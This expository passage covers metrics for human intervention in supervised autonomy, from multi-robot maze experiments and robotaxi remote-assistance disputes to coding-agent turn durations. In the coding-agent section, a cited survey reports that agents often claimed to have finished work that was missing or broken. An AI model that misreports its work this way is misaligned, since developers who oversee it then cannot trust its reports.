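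Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, report more results from the same experiment, including a candidate for a key performance parameter: the average time a person took to find a city. This time correlated with the person's score at −0.717 (the paper misprints it as −717), so people who found cities faster tended to score higher. This suggested that help with the map would improve the whole team's results.

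### How neglect time changed with team size

The first three rows of the table show the average times Crandall and Cummings measured for each robot. The other rows follow from these times if one cycle is their sum.

| | 2 robots | 4 robots | 6 robots | 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction time | 18.2 seconds | 16.9 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 15.7 seconds |
| Neglect time | 22.3 seconds | 36.6 seconds | 44.7 seconds | 52.2 seconds |
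| Wait time | 8.7 seconds | 26.9 seconds | 45.0 seconds | 67.6 seconds |
| Interventions per robot per hour | 73 | 45 | 34 | 27 |
| Robot attention demand | 45% | 32% | 26% | 23% |
| Share of time the operator was busy | 74% | 84% | 90% | 93% |

The robots ran the same software in every session, yet their neglect time more than doubled between the smallest and largest teams. Crandall and Cummings give two explanations.

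People with few robots micromanaged them. Crandall and Cummings measured neglect time from the end of a visit until the robot reached its goal or the operator returned to it, whichever came first. People with two robots used their spare time to change a robot's goal or route when it seemed to behave erratically. These interventions ended many periods of neglect while the robot could still have worked alone. People with more robots paid less attention to small movements and usually left each robot until it reached its goal. Olsen and Goodrich had linked early intervention to distrust, but in this test having less to do was enough to make people intervene early more often.

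The other explanation is that robots in larger teams made longer trips. Teams of every size collected the objects near the exits, but the larger teams also sent robots to goals deeper in the maze. A robot that needs help only when it arrives can be left alone longer if its destination is further away.

Crandall and Cummings do not estimate how much each explanation contributed. A log could help separate the explanations. Comparing only trips of similar length would remove most of the effect of distance, and recording how each period of neglect ended would show how many periods the operator cut short.

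Intervention frequency and robot attention demand both depend on how many robots each operator runs, so neither describes the robot alone. A tester who gave each operator two robots would record 73 interventions per robot per hour and a robot attention demand of 45% of clock time. With eight of the same robots, the figures would be 27 interventions and 23%. Attention demand is somewhat more stable, since it fell by about half while the frequency fell by nearly two thirds. A manufacturer that reports either figure should also report how many robots each operator was running.

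Operators intervened less often per robot in large teams because they had no time to intervene more, so the lower frequency does not mean that the robots were doing better. With eight robots, each robot spent half its time waiting. The operators' workload rose from about 146 interventions an hour with two robots to 212 with eight.

The last row of the table also raises doubts about a common rule of thumb. Cummings and Mitchell report several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. People in the maze experiment passed that level with only two robots but got better results with four. With two robots, they were busy partly by choice, so their high share of busy time did not show that they had reached their limit.

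### Four ways to estimate fan-out

Crandall and Cummings tested whether four published methods for estimating fan-out could use measurements from one team size to predict the observed fan-out of four to six robots. The methods were Olsen and Wood's average number of active robots, the original formula, the revised formula, and the performance curves of Crandall's 2005 model, which give the team size with the highest predicted score.

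The first three rows of the next table come from applying the methods to the average times above, and the last row gives the reported predictions.

| Method | From 2 robots | From 4 robots | From 6 robots | From 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number active | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Original formula | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Revised formula | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Performance curves | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

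(For the original formula with two robots, Crandall and Cummings give 2.45 in the text of their conference paper, but their averages work out to 2.22.)

No method gave an estimate of four to six robots from every team size. The average number of active robots cannot exceed the number of robots in the team. Olsen and Wood intended their method for people with more robots than they could use, and it gave a reasonable estimate only from teams of eight.

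The original formula has a similar fault, which is less obvious. Suppose that an operator is always attending to one robot or another and that no robot ever waits. With *N* robots, each robot is alone while the operator visits the other *N* − 1, so neglect time is (*N* − 1) × interaction time. The formula then gives

(*N* − 1) + 1 = *N*,

which is simply the number of robots the experimenter handed over. People with two robots came close to this by filling much of their spare time with corrections, and the formula gave 2.2. A designer who tested only two robots could easily conclude that two was the limit. In larger teams the estimate falls below *N* because robots have to wait.

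The revised formula gave the most consistent estimates but also the lowest. Crandall and Cummings see its consistency as an argument for using all three classes of measure, because it is the only one of the four methods that includes attention allocation. The consistency is weak evidence for this. The estimates stayed level because neglect time and wait time happened to rise together, and they were low at least partly because the formula counts queue waits twice. A designer who followed the estimates would have given each operator one or two robots, although people did better with four.

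The performance curves came closest on average. Crandall and Cummings suspect that these estimates were still too low because the model relies on averages. A robot that always needs help after 50 seconds is easier to plan for than one that needs it after 10 to 90 seconds, even if the average is the same. The model also assumes that scores level off after the peak, but in the experiment they seemed to fall with more than six robots.

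### A simulation built from all three classes

Crandall and Cummings then built a simulation that used the whole range of recorded behaviour instead of averages. It modelled how robots behave during a visit, how they behave alone, how long the operator takes to choose a robot, and which robot the operator chooses. The last two represent attention allocation. For each prediction, they averaged 10,000 simulated results.

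The simulation reproduced the conditions it was based on reasonably well. For example, when based on recordings of two-robot teams, it predicted the number of objects those teams collected to within the standard error. Its predictions for other team sizes followed the real trends, but tended to slightly underestimate how many objects were collected and overestimate how many robots were lost.

The errors were larger when the predicted team differed more in size from the recorded one, and predictions from two-robot teams were the worst. The change in neglect time helps explain this, because people with two robots made many corrections that someone with eight would have no time to make. People's choices also changed. Crandall and Cummings estimated how often operators attended to the robot that most needed it, and this percentage fell as the team grew.

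Crandall and Cummings (2008) conclude in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, the project's final report, that measures from only two of the three classes are not enough to predict a team's results. Their experiment does not isolate this effect, though, because the simulation added attention allocation and replaced averages with full distributions at the same time. Either change could have improved the predictions.

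They suggest recording several team sizes and modelling how behaviour changes between them, which would require larger studies. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) modelled one such change in *Modeling Workload Impact*. They found that vehicles waited longer for attention when the operator was busier. Adding this relationship to a simulation made it match the recorded data more closely and made its predictions for other teams more accurate.

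### Predicting the effect of a better robot

In 2009, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, tested whether a simulation could predict the effect of a new design before anyone used it. They first recorded people working without any new aids. The simulation then rebuilt a session from pieces of these recordings:

1. It draws a time for the operator to choose the next robot, taken from a similar moment in the recordings. All the robots carry on with what they were doing.
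2. It chooses a robot in the way the recorded operators did.
3. It draws a recorded visit to a robot in the same state, such as waiting for help to pick up an object. The clock moves forward by the length of the visit.
4. It draws a recorded period alone, which the robot follows until its next visit, and returns to the first step.

When an operator returned to a robot early, the recording did not show what the robot would have done if left alone for longer. Crandall and colleagues describe filling this gap either by simulating the robot's behaviour or by using the ending of another recording in which a robot passed through similar states. This reduces the effect of micromanagement, because a nervous operator's early return no longer has to be treated as the point at which the robot stopped being able to work alone. But an ending taken from another recording may be too favourable if the operator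 came back because of a problem that the recorded states do not show.

The maze experiment for this study had 64 participants in four groups of 16. One group had no aids. The second had software that suggested two possible cities on the map and was right about 70 to 75% of the time. In the third, idle robots chose their own next destination and set off after 15 seconds unless the operator overruled them. The fourth had both aids. Every participant worked with 2, 4, 6 and 8 robots.

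To predict the effect of the city suggestions, Crandall and colleagues shortened the map searches in the recordings by about 5 seconds on average, based on a separate test. For the self-directed robots, they replaced long idle periods with recordings of robots that had just received a new goal. They also scaled the results to correct for errors in the original model. These are the predicted improvements in score:

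| Change | 2 robots | 4 robots | 6 robots | 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City suggestions | 15% | 21% | 16% | 26% |
| Self-directed robots | 4% | 10% | 18% | 23% |
| Both | 16% | 33% | 41% | 59% |

All the predictions for the city suggestions fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the real results. For the self-directed robots, the predicted numbers of objects collected were also within the intervals, but operators with two robots lost more robots than predicted. Crandall and colleagues think people may have relied too much on the robots to get themselves out in time, though they had no evidence for this. When operators had both aids, the predictions were too optimistic for every team size, but only the predicted number of objects collected by four-robot teams fell outside the interval.

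This was a better test than the 2007 one, because the model was built without recordings of the designs whose results it predicted. But it was not very strict, because groups of 16 give wide confidence intervals. Only the group with both aids collected significantly more objects than the group with neither. The researchers also built a separate model for each team size, so the results do not show whether recordings of two-robot teams can be used to predict the performance of eight-robot teams.

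### Telling the operator which robot to help

In the 2009 recordings of operators working without aids, many of those with eight robots divided their attention poorly. They sent too many robots into the maze and then made a burst of route changes in the last minute to get them out, often too late. Only three of the 16 operators chose to leave some robots unused. An observer counting interventions would have recorded a sharp rise in that last minute, caused largely by the operators' earlier decisions rather than by any change in what the robots could do.

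Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, used the simulation to look for a better way to divide attention among eight robots. They ranked robots by what they needed, such as a new destination or help with an object, and allowed a different ranking for each of the eight minutes. With 24 possible rankings per minute, there were 24⁸, or about 110 billion, possible plans. They searched these with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best plans found so far. The simulation predicted that the chosen plan would raise the average score by nearly three points, mainly by cutting robot losses by more than half.

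Crandall and Cummings tested the plan with 12 new participants, who each ran eight robots in three modes. In manual mode, participants chose robots themselves. In guided mode, the screen highlighted the robots that the plan recommended, and participants could ignore it. In automatic mode, the computer chose the next robot, although participants could switch off a recommendation.

The plan brought no significant improvement. Average scores were slightly higher in the manual and guided modes than in automatic mode, but the differences among the three were small enough to be due to chance.

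A computer upgrade since the earlier study had inadvertently made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time to find a city from 20 seconds to 15 and made the model's predictions less accurate. Crandall and colleagues corrected the model for this, but it still predicted too many objects and fewer than half as many lost robots as they observed. The remaining error came partly from interaction time, which was 1.6 seconds longer in automatic mode than in the earlier study because people had not chosen the robot themselves and sometimes needed longer to understand its situation.

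A delay of 1.6 seconds matters when visits are frequent. At the rate of the eight-robot teams in 2007, an operator makes about 28 visits in an 8-minute session, so the delay adds up to about 45 seconds, or 9% of the session. When Crandall and colleagues put the longer times into the model, its predictions fell well within the confidence intervals. They could only do this after the experiment, because nobody had known beforehand that the new way of choosing robots would make visits longer.

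People rated their workload lowest in automatic mode, but eight of the 12 liked it least, and many were frustrated that they couldn't choose robots themselves. Eight preferred guided mode. Participants followed the plan about 60% of the time in guided mode, compared with 50% in manual mode, where they could not see it. Several said the highlighting drew their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed. Crandall and colleagues concluded that a model like theirs should guide operators' attention but let them choose the robot.

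## Time and distance between interventions in vehicles and field robots

In a simulated maze, researchers can decide how many robots each person runs and how long each session lasts. Engineers who test a vehicle on a public road have much less control, because the traffic differs on every trip and the person on board must take over whenever something looks dangerous. They can still record how far the vehicle travels, how long it runs and how often someone takes over, which gives two averages:

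mean distance between interventions = total distance ÷ number of interventions

mean time between interventions = total operating time ÷ number of interventions

A car that covers 200 miles in 10 hours with 5 interventions has a mean distance between interventions of 40 miles and a mean time of 2 hours. The mean distance is the mean time multiplied by the average speed, here 20 miles per hour. Unlike the mean time, the mean distance does not increase just because the car drives more slowly.

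### The San Diego mail vehicle

Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, used both averages for a small electric vehicle that delivered mail at the University of California San Diego. Over four months in the summer and fall of 2019, it made 24 round trips of 1.9 kilometres to one college and 29 of 1.6 kilometres to another. A safety driver supervised it the whole time, and a second person took notes on the interventions and the weather. A logging device recorded when autonomous mode went off and came back on, so Paz and colleagues could average the autonomous and manual stretches separately:

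| Average per intervention | Summer | Fall | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous distance | 414 metres | 283 metres | 380 metres |
| Autonomous time | 114 seconds | 84 seconds | 106 seconds |
| Manual distance | 24 metres | 19 metres | 23 metres |
| Manual time | 12.8 seconds | 11.5 seconds | 12.5 seconds |

The autonomous time of 106 seconds runs from the end of one intervention to the start of the next. Adding the 12.5 seconds of manual driving gives about 119 seconds between the starts of consecutive interventions, or 30 interventions per hour of operation. The safety driver drove about 10% of the time but only 6% of the distance, because the vehicle moved about half as fast under manual control. Anyone who reports a percentage of manual driving therefore has to state whether it refers to time or distance. Neither percentage includes monitoring, which took up the rest of the safety driver's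 time.

Paz and colleagues rejected raw counts because five interventions could occur in 10 miles or in 10,000. In their own data, the vehicle needed help more often per kilometre in the fall than in the summer, although the averages imply fewer interventions in the fall, about 61 compared with 175. The count was lower because the vehicle drove only 17 kilometres by itself in the fall, compared with about 73 in the summer. Paz and colleagues attribute the higher fall rate to the extra traffic and pedestrians when students moved in and classes began.

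The type of road also affects the averages. About 58% of one route and 22% of the other was alleys, walkways and similar places without marked lanes. On one walkway the vehicle had to pass between metal bollards with about 11 centimetres to spare on each side, and the safety driver often took over there. Moving the bollards apart would have improved the averages without any change to the vehicle. Paz and colleagues recommend comparing vehicles on one type of road at a time, although the averages they report combine both routes. They also mapped the interventions, which clustered around intersections, walkways and construction sites.

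The same safety driver made every intervention. This makes the two seasons easier to compare, but it means the study cannot show how much the averages would change with a more nervous driver.

### California's disengagement reports

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report their disengagements every year. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes a disengagement as an event in which the safety driver takes control because of a technology failure or other concern. The reports for December 2024 to November 2025 cover more than 9 million miles.

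Companies cannot be ranked fairly by miles per disengagement, because they test in different conditions. Suppose two companies test identical cars that need help once every 1,000 miles on highways and once every 100 miles in a city. The first company drives 9,000 miles on highways and 1,000 in the city, and has 19 disengagements, or one every 526 miles. The second does the reverse and has 91, or one every 110 miles. The first company's cars appear almost five times as good. A company could get a similar advantage by not testing in the rain.

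Instructions to safety drivers also affect disengagement counts. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even though its testing may be safer. Ranking companies by disengagements would therefore favor the one that takes more risks.

Companies may also leave out events that an outsider would count. In a February 2026 letter, the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey compared two accounts of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles in 2020, or about one every 29,000 miles. But an anonymous former remote operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene around 30 times a day. The office called the reason for the discrepancy unclear. The two figures may cover different events or different cars, since California's reports include only testing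 on the state's roads.

California has replaced disengagement reports with reports of system failures. The state adopted the new regulations on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds that the state will also collect data on miles travelled, hard braking and immobilized vehicles. What a company must report depends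 on its type of permit and on whether the vehicle requires a driver, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech.

The change is like counting robot A's rescues but not its operator's needless corrections. It removes a reason for companies to discourage cautious takeovers. But someone now has to decide whether each takeover followed a failure or was precautionary, and if the driver acts early enough, there is no proof either way. Companies that classify doubtful cases differently will still get different rates. The department also notes that stakeholders advocated for the new measure to avoid burdensome reporting of routine events, so better statistics were not the only reason for the change.

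### Miles and minutes in the Cruise dispute

A driverless car has no safety driver, so help with its driving usually comes from remote staff. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that workers at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise had recently taken its driverless cars off the road after one dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and California suspended the company's permits.

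Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News that remote staff assisted the cars 2 to 4% of the time on average. CNBC's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) reports his explanation that the newspaper's figure was how often the cars started a remote assistance session. The software often started one before it was certain to need help, and it resolved many sessions before a person looked at them. Many others were confirmation requests that took seconds, and some took longer because a person had to guide the car through a tricky situation. A Cruise spokesperson then told CNBC that the cars started a session every four to five miles, not every 2.5, and repeated the 2 to 4% figure.

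The miles and the percentage can both be true, because they measure different things. They are connected by the average length of a session:

session length = share of time × distance between sessions ÷ average speed.

The speed is missing from both accounts. The table assumes 12 miles per hour, which is plausible for city driving with stops:

| Distance between sessions | Time between sessions, start to start | Session length at 2% | Session length at 4% |
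|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 miles | 12.5 minutes | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 4 miles | 20 minutes | 24 seconds | 48 seconds |
| 5 miles | 25 minutes | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |

All the times would be half as long at 24 miles per hour. The newspaper's figure and Vogt's would therefore both be correct if sessions averaged between 15 seconds and a minute. That range fits Vogt's description, since nine sessions of 10 seconds and one of 5 minutes would average 39 seconds.

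Vogt used the percentage to argue that cutting remote assistance much further would not save much money. It is the right measure for that purpose, but requests can be very frequent even if they take up a small share of the time, as with robot C. The number of sessions is closer to what the newspaper wanted to know, but it overstates the number of interventions. If the software resolved half of the sessions before anyone looked, people intervened only every 8 to 10 miles. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* (2023) misses this distinction in its headline, because a session can start without the car requiring help.

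Cruise never disclosed the proportion of sessions in which a person took any action, a figure that would have settled much of the argument. Cruise reported the other figures itself, and California had suspended its permits partly under a rule about misrepresenting safety information.

CNBC also interviewed Mary Cummings, Crandall's former co-author, who had since advised the US government on vehicle safety. She said it was standard practice to have people on call for drones and robots, but she was concerned about how companies used them. She wanted to know whether the car in the San Francisco collision had called for help and what the person on duty did, which no one could have learned from an average number of miles or minutes between interventions. Cruise declined to say whether the car had called.

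### Remote staff per robotaxi

The Cruise spokesperson said the company had roughly one remote agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. That is fewer cars per agent than the fan-out, which is 25 to 50 if each car takes 2 to 4% of an agent's time. At 15 to 20 cars each, Cruise's agents would have been busy 30% to 80% of the time.

The spare time let the agents answer quickly. According to the spokesperson, they answered more than 98% of sessions within 3 seconds. An agent working alone with 20 cars that each took 3% of the agent's time could not have done this, because more than half the requests would have arrived while the agent was helping another car. If 20 agents share 400 such cars, which is still 20 cars per agent, only about 2% of requests have to wait, according to a standard queueing formula that assumes requests arrive at random.

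Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that covers more than 4 million miles and provides more than 400,000 rides a week. That is 43 vehicles per agent, but not every vehicle is on the road at once. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour. If the cars average 12 miles per hour, about 2,000 are driving at a time, or 28 per agent.

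These figures set an upper limit on how much remote help the cars get. If each agent covers 28 cars on the road, a car can take at most 3.6% of an agent's time on average. Seventy agents supply about 706,000 minutes a week, or 1.8 minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. Robot A takes 2 operator minutes per delivery, but the comparison favors Waymo because its figure excludes the time people spend cleaning, charging and repairing the cars.

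Waymo's staffing figures show that people spend little time on each car, but not how often they intervene. The cars drive about 340 miles for each hour that an agent is on duty. If agents spend half their time on requests and each request takes 10 seconds, they handle 180 an hour, or one every 1.9 miles. If each takes a minute, they handle 30 an hour, or one every 11 miles. The same staffing is consistent with either rate, and with much lower ones if agents are mostly idle. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) takes the ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting human input, but the cars could still be making short requests every couple of miles.

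Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock would take about 294 people working 40 hours a week, or one for every 10 cars in the February fleet. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, which puts the fleet at more than 3,800 vehicles by September 2026, instead describes the company as employing only 70 agents.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff stepped in, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency varies for Aurora's driverless trucks. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, replied that the rates are confidential and that companies' figures are not comparable because nobody has standardized them. Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material" to understanding how its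 system performs, because its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers. That is a good reason not to count every request as an intervention. But Waymo could have reported only the requests that an agent answered, and the senator had also asked how often human input changed the car's driving plan.

Motional disclosed that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were for help in getting around unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share had fallen to about 6% by 2026. The drop suggests that the cars improved at this task, but without the total number of interactions it does not show that they needed less help overall.

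The companies' replies describe different kinds of remote work as well. Waymo's agents respond only to requests and do not watch the cars. Zoox's remote staff monitor its robotaxis and give guidance when the software requests it. Tesla's staff can drive a car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Hours of remote work would therefore not be equivalent across companies even if they all counted them the same way.

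Companies and governments set staffing ratios, so a ratio can differ from the fan-out. Zoox measures how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary, which keeps the number of cars per operator below the fan-out. A company could also exceed the fan-out by letting its cars wait at the roadside. According to Human Progress, regulators in China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly because of concern about taxi drivers' jobs, and have since relaxed the rule. A ratio set for such reasons is almost no evidence of what the cars can do.

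Even a brief intervention can have serious consequences. Markey's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The exchange would have counted as one intervention and probably lasted only seconds.

### A scale for field robots

The web page *Levels of Autonomy for Robots* defines levels of autonomy for robots on farms and in similar places by the time between interventions. The scale probably first appeared in *Levels of Autonomy for Field Robots*, an article listed in the page's references.

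| Level | Human role | Time between interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Operates the robot manually | Not applicable |
| 1, "hands off" | Stays within sight of the robot | 5 minutes |
| 2, "eyes off" | Stays on site or nearby | 1 hour |
| 3, "mind off" | Oversees many robots | 8 hours |
| 4, "monitoring off" | Supervises from off site | 3 days |
| 5, "development off" | Leaves the robots to adapt and improve by themselves | Extended operation |

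From level 1 to level 4, the time between interventions increases roughly tenfold with each level. At level 1, a person has to follow the robot through the field or sit in the cab of a tractor that steers itself. At level 2, the person can do other work in the field but has to be ready to rescue the robot. At level 3, the person looks after several robots and occasionally changes a battery or makes a repair.

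The scale is more useful to a farmer than Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels because it indicates roughly how often someone has to attend to the robot. It also shows that an interval between interventions that is long for one robot may be short for a fleet. If 20 robots each need help every 8 hours, a person has to intervene every 24 minutes on average.

The scale leaves out how long each intervention takes, so a robot that needs 2 hours of repairs after every 8 hours of work ranks one level above a robot that needs a minute of help every hour. It also leaves open whether a planned battery change counts as an intervention. If it does, a robot whose battery lasts 4 hours cannot reach level 3, however well it drives.

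The human role and the time between interventions do not always indicate the same level. At 12 miles per hour, each Cruise car started a session with a remote agent every 20 to 25 minutes, which is between levels 1 and 2. But the cars had nobody on board or nearby, and each agent covered 15 to 20 of them, which is closer to level 3. This was possible because most sessions were short and agents could handle them from anywhere, whereas a robot stuck in mud between two rows of maize needs someone to walk out to it.

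### Uncertainty when interventions are rare

Intervention frequency is harder to measure when a robot needs fewer interventions. If Paz and colleagues' vehicle had finished its trips without any, their formula would have divided by zero and given an infinite mean distance between interventions, even though the vehicle might still have needed help on a later trip.

A better question is how high the rate could be without making such a record very unlikely. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours with no interventions. If interventions are independent of each other and occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of having none in 100 hours is e^(−100λ). This falls to 5% when

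e^(−100λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ 100 ≈ 0.03.

At 95% confidence, the rate could therefore be as high as about 3 interventions per 100 hours, or one every 33 hours. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 1 in 20 such tests would pass without an intervention. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about 3 divided by the length of the test. The limit rises with each intervention:

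| Interventions in 100 hours | Upper limit per 100 hours, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 17.0 |

The rule also determines how long a test has to be. To demonstrate a mean time of 8 hours between interventions, as level 3 of the field-robot scale requires, a robot has to work for 24 hours without an intervention. Level 4 requires a mean of 3 days, so the robot has to work for 9 days without one. If it needs help even once, the test has to be longer.

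Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* (2026) points out that even 100 flawless rides reveal little, because human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes. If each ride is 5 miles, 100 flawless rides show only that the car can average at least 167 miles between mistakes. To show that it averages at least 50,000 miles between serious crashes, it would have to drive 150,000 miles without one. Waymo, which reports more than 270 million driverless miles up to July 2026, has enough data for such comparisons, but a new company does not.

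The best argument for counting interventions, despite their faults, is that they are much more frequent than crashes, so engineers can see sooner whether a new version of the software has changed their number. Paz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, which found that self-driving vehicles would need tens to hundreds of years of driving to demonstrate their reliability in terms of injuries and deaths. Comparing intervention rates still requires a fairly large number of interventions. Waymo's 21 disengagements in 600,000 miles give an average of 29,000 miles per disengagement, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19,000 to 46,000. If another company reported 42 over the same distance, the difference would be fairly convincing, but a difference between 2 and 4 could easily be chance.

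All these limits assume that interventions are independent and occur at a constant rate, which is often untrue of real vehicles. The San Diego vehicle's interventions per kilometre rose by almost half when the students returned, so a limit calculated from its summer trips would have been too optimistic for the fall. A software update can also suddenly raise or lower the rate, which makes the miles driven before it weaker evidence about the current version.

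Interventions also come in bursts. If a city closes a road, every robotaxi that reaches the closure may request help within a few minutes. Suppose interventions always come in groups of ten. If a fleet goes 100 hours without an intervention, the rule of three applies to the groups, not to individual interventions. The rate could be as high as 3 groups, or 30 interventions, per 100 hours, which is ten times the limit for independent interventions.

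## Interventions in the work of software agents

A coding agent is a large language model with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. A developer types an instruction, called a prompt, and the agent uses its tools one after another until it finishes, asks a question or the developer interrupts it. This stretch of work is one turn. Turns correspond roughly to a robot's periods of neglect, and a developer can intervene in four ways:

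- sending a prompt after a turn, with a new task or a correction to the last one
- approving or rejecting an action, such as a command that deletes files, before the agent can carry it out
- interrupting the agent during a turn
- answering a question from the agent

Turn duration is easy to read from a log, but it can be much longer than the agent's neglect time. An agent that misreads its instructions in the first minute and spends the next 39 minutes writing the wrong program has a turn duration of 40 minutes but a neglect time of about 1 minute. A turn can also end before the work is done. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

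The developer may also watch the agent during the turn. In the same survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. A log of prompts and interruptions leaves out this monitoring, just as the log of Urbie's mouse clicks did.

### How long turns last

The main source on turn duration is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat after mid-January. These figures are self-reported and cover one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming.

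Anthropic considers the longest turns the most revealing because they come from the most ambitious uses. But the 99.9th percentile depends on only one turn in 1,000, so it is also sensitive to who is using the product. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 turns last more than 45 minutes, which puts the 99.9th percentile above 45 minutes. If the number of users then doubles, and the new users send as many prompts but have no turns that long, the proportion drops to 1 in 1,000 and the percentile falls to 45 minutes, even though the existing users have not changed what they do. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which Anthropic offers as one possible reason for the decline. Another is that people came back from the holidays and replaced hobby projects with more narrowly defined work.

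Two other datasets show the same pattern of many short turns and a few very long ones. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. jellyfishresearch, in *AI Agent Autonomy*, used records from companies connected to Jellyfish, a commercial analytics service. The figures are all for Claude Code:

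| | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 45 seconds | 25 to 45 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| jellyfishresearch | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

Because jellyfishresearch adds 1 to the number of minutes between the start and end of each turn, the median of 1 minute is the lowest possible value and not really a measurement. The longest turns also include a lot of waiting. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish, and another just checked on something every 10 minutes.

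### Faster models and parallel work

A better agent can have shorter turns. Anthropic notes that a more capable model may finish the same work sooner, and that an agent can start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of a task at the same time. The company also sells a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly.

Suppose a developer spends 2 minutes writing each instruction, the agent then works for 30 minutes, and the developer starts the next task immediately. The table shows what happens if the agent becomes 2.5 times as fast, or if it divides the original work equally among four subagents without any loss:

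| Agent | Turn duration | Prompts per hour | Share of developer's time | Developer minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 minutes | 1.9 | 6% | 2 |
| 2.5 times as fast | 12 minutes | 4.3 | 14% | 2 |
| Four subagents | 7.5 minutes | 6.3 | 21% | 2 |

The two quicker agents do the same tasks with the same developer effort, but appear less autonomous when measured by turn duration, intervention frequency or share of clock time. This is the reverse of the slow robot problem, and measuring developer minutes per task again avoids it.

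The number of actions an agent takes per prompt doesn't depend on how fast the agent works. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and a typical session had about four turns. Prompts led to about 5 actions when the user appeared to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user appeared to be an expert.

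Part of that difference comes from the work itself. Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step on its five-point expertise scale after adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value, the user's occupation, the month and the model family. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions (1.09⁴), compared with 140% more in the unadjusted figures. Expertise is also hard to separate from intervention, because Claude rated each user's expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user.

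An agent can also take more actions per prompt by working inefficiently, for example by running a failing test ten times.

### Turn duration and the time horizon

People often confuse turn duration with the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimated a horizon of nearly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. A model with a 5-hour horizon might complete a task of that length in 20 minutes.

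A model in METR's evaluation works without human help and its mistakes have no real consequences, while a developer using Claude Code can step in at any time. METR's time horizon therefore estimates what a model can do alone, while turn duration in Claude Code measures how long people let it run in practice.

Anthropic explains most of this and warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. It still compares the 5 hours with its 99.9th percentile turn length, about 42 minutes, and concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. These numbers don't support that conclusion. If an agent works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn contains nearly 5 hours of human work, and there is no gap. Five hours is also a generous estimate of how much work a developer could sensibly hand over, because the model fails half the time on tasks of that length.

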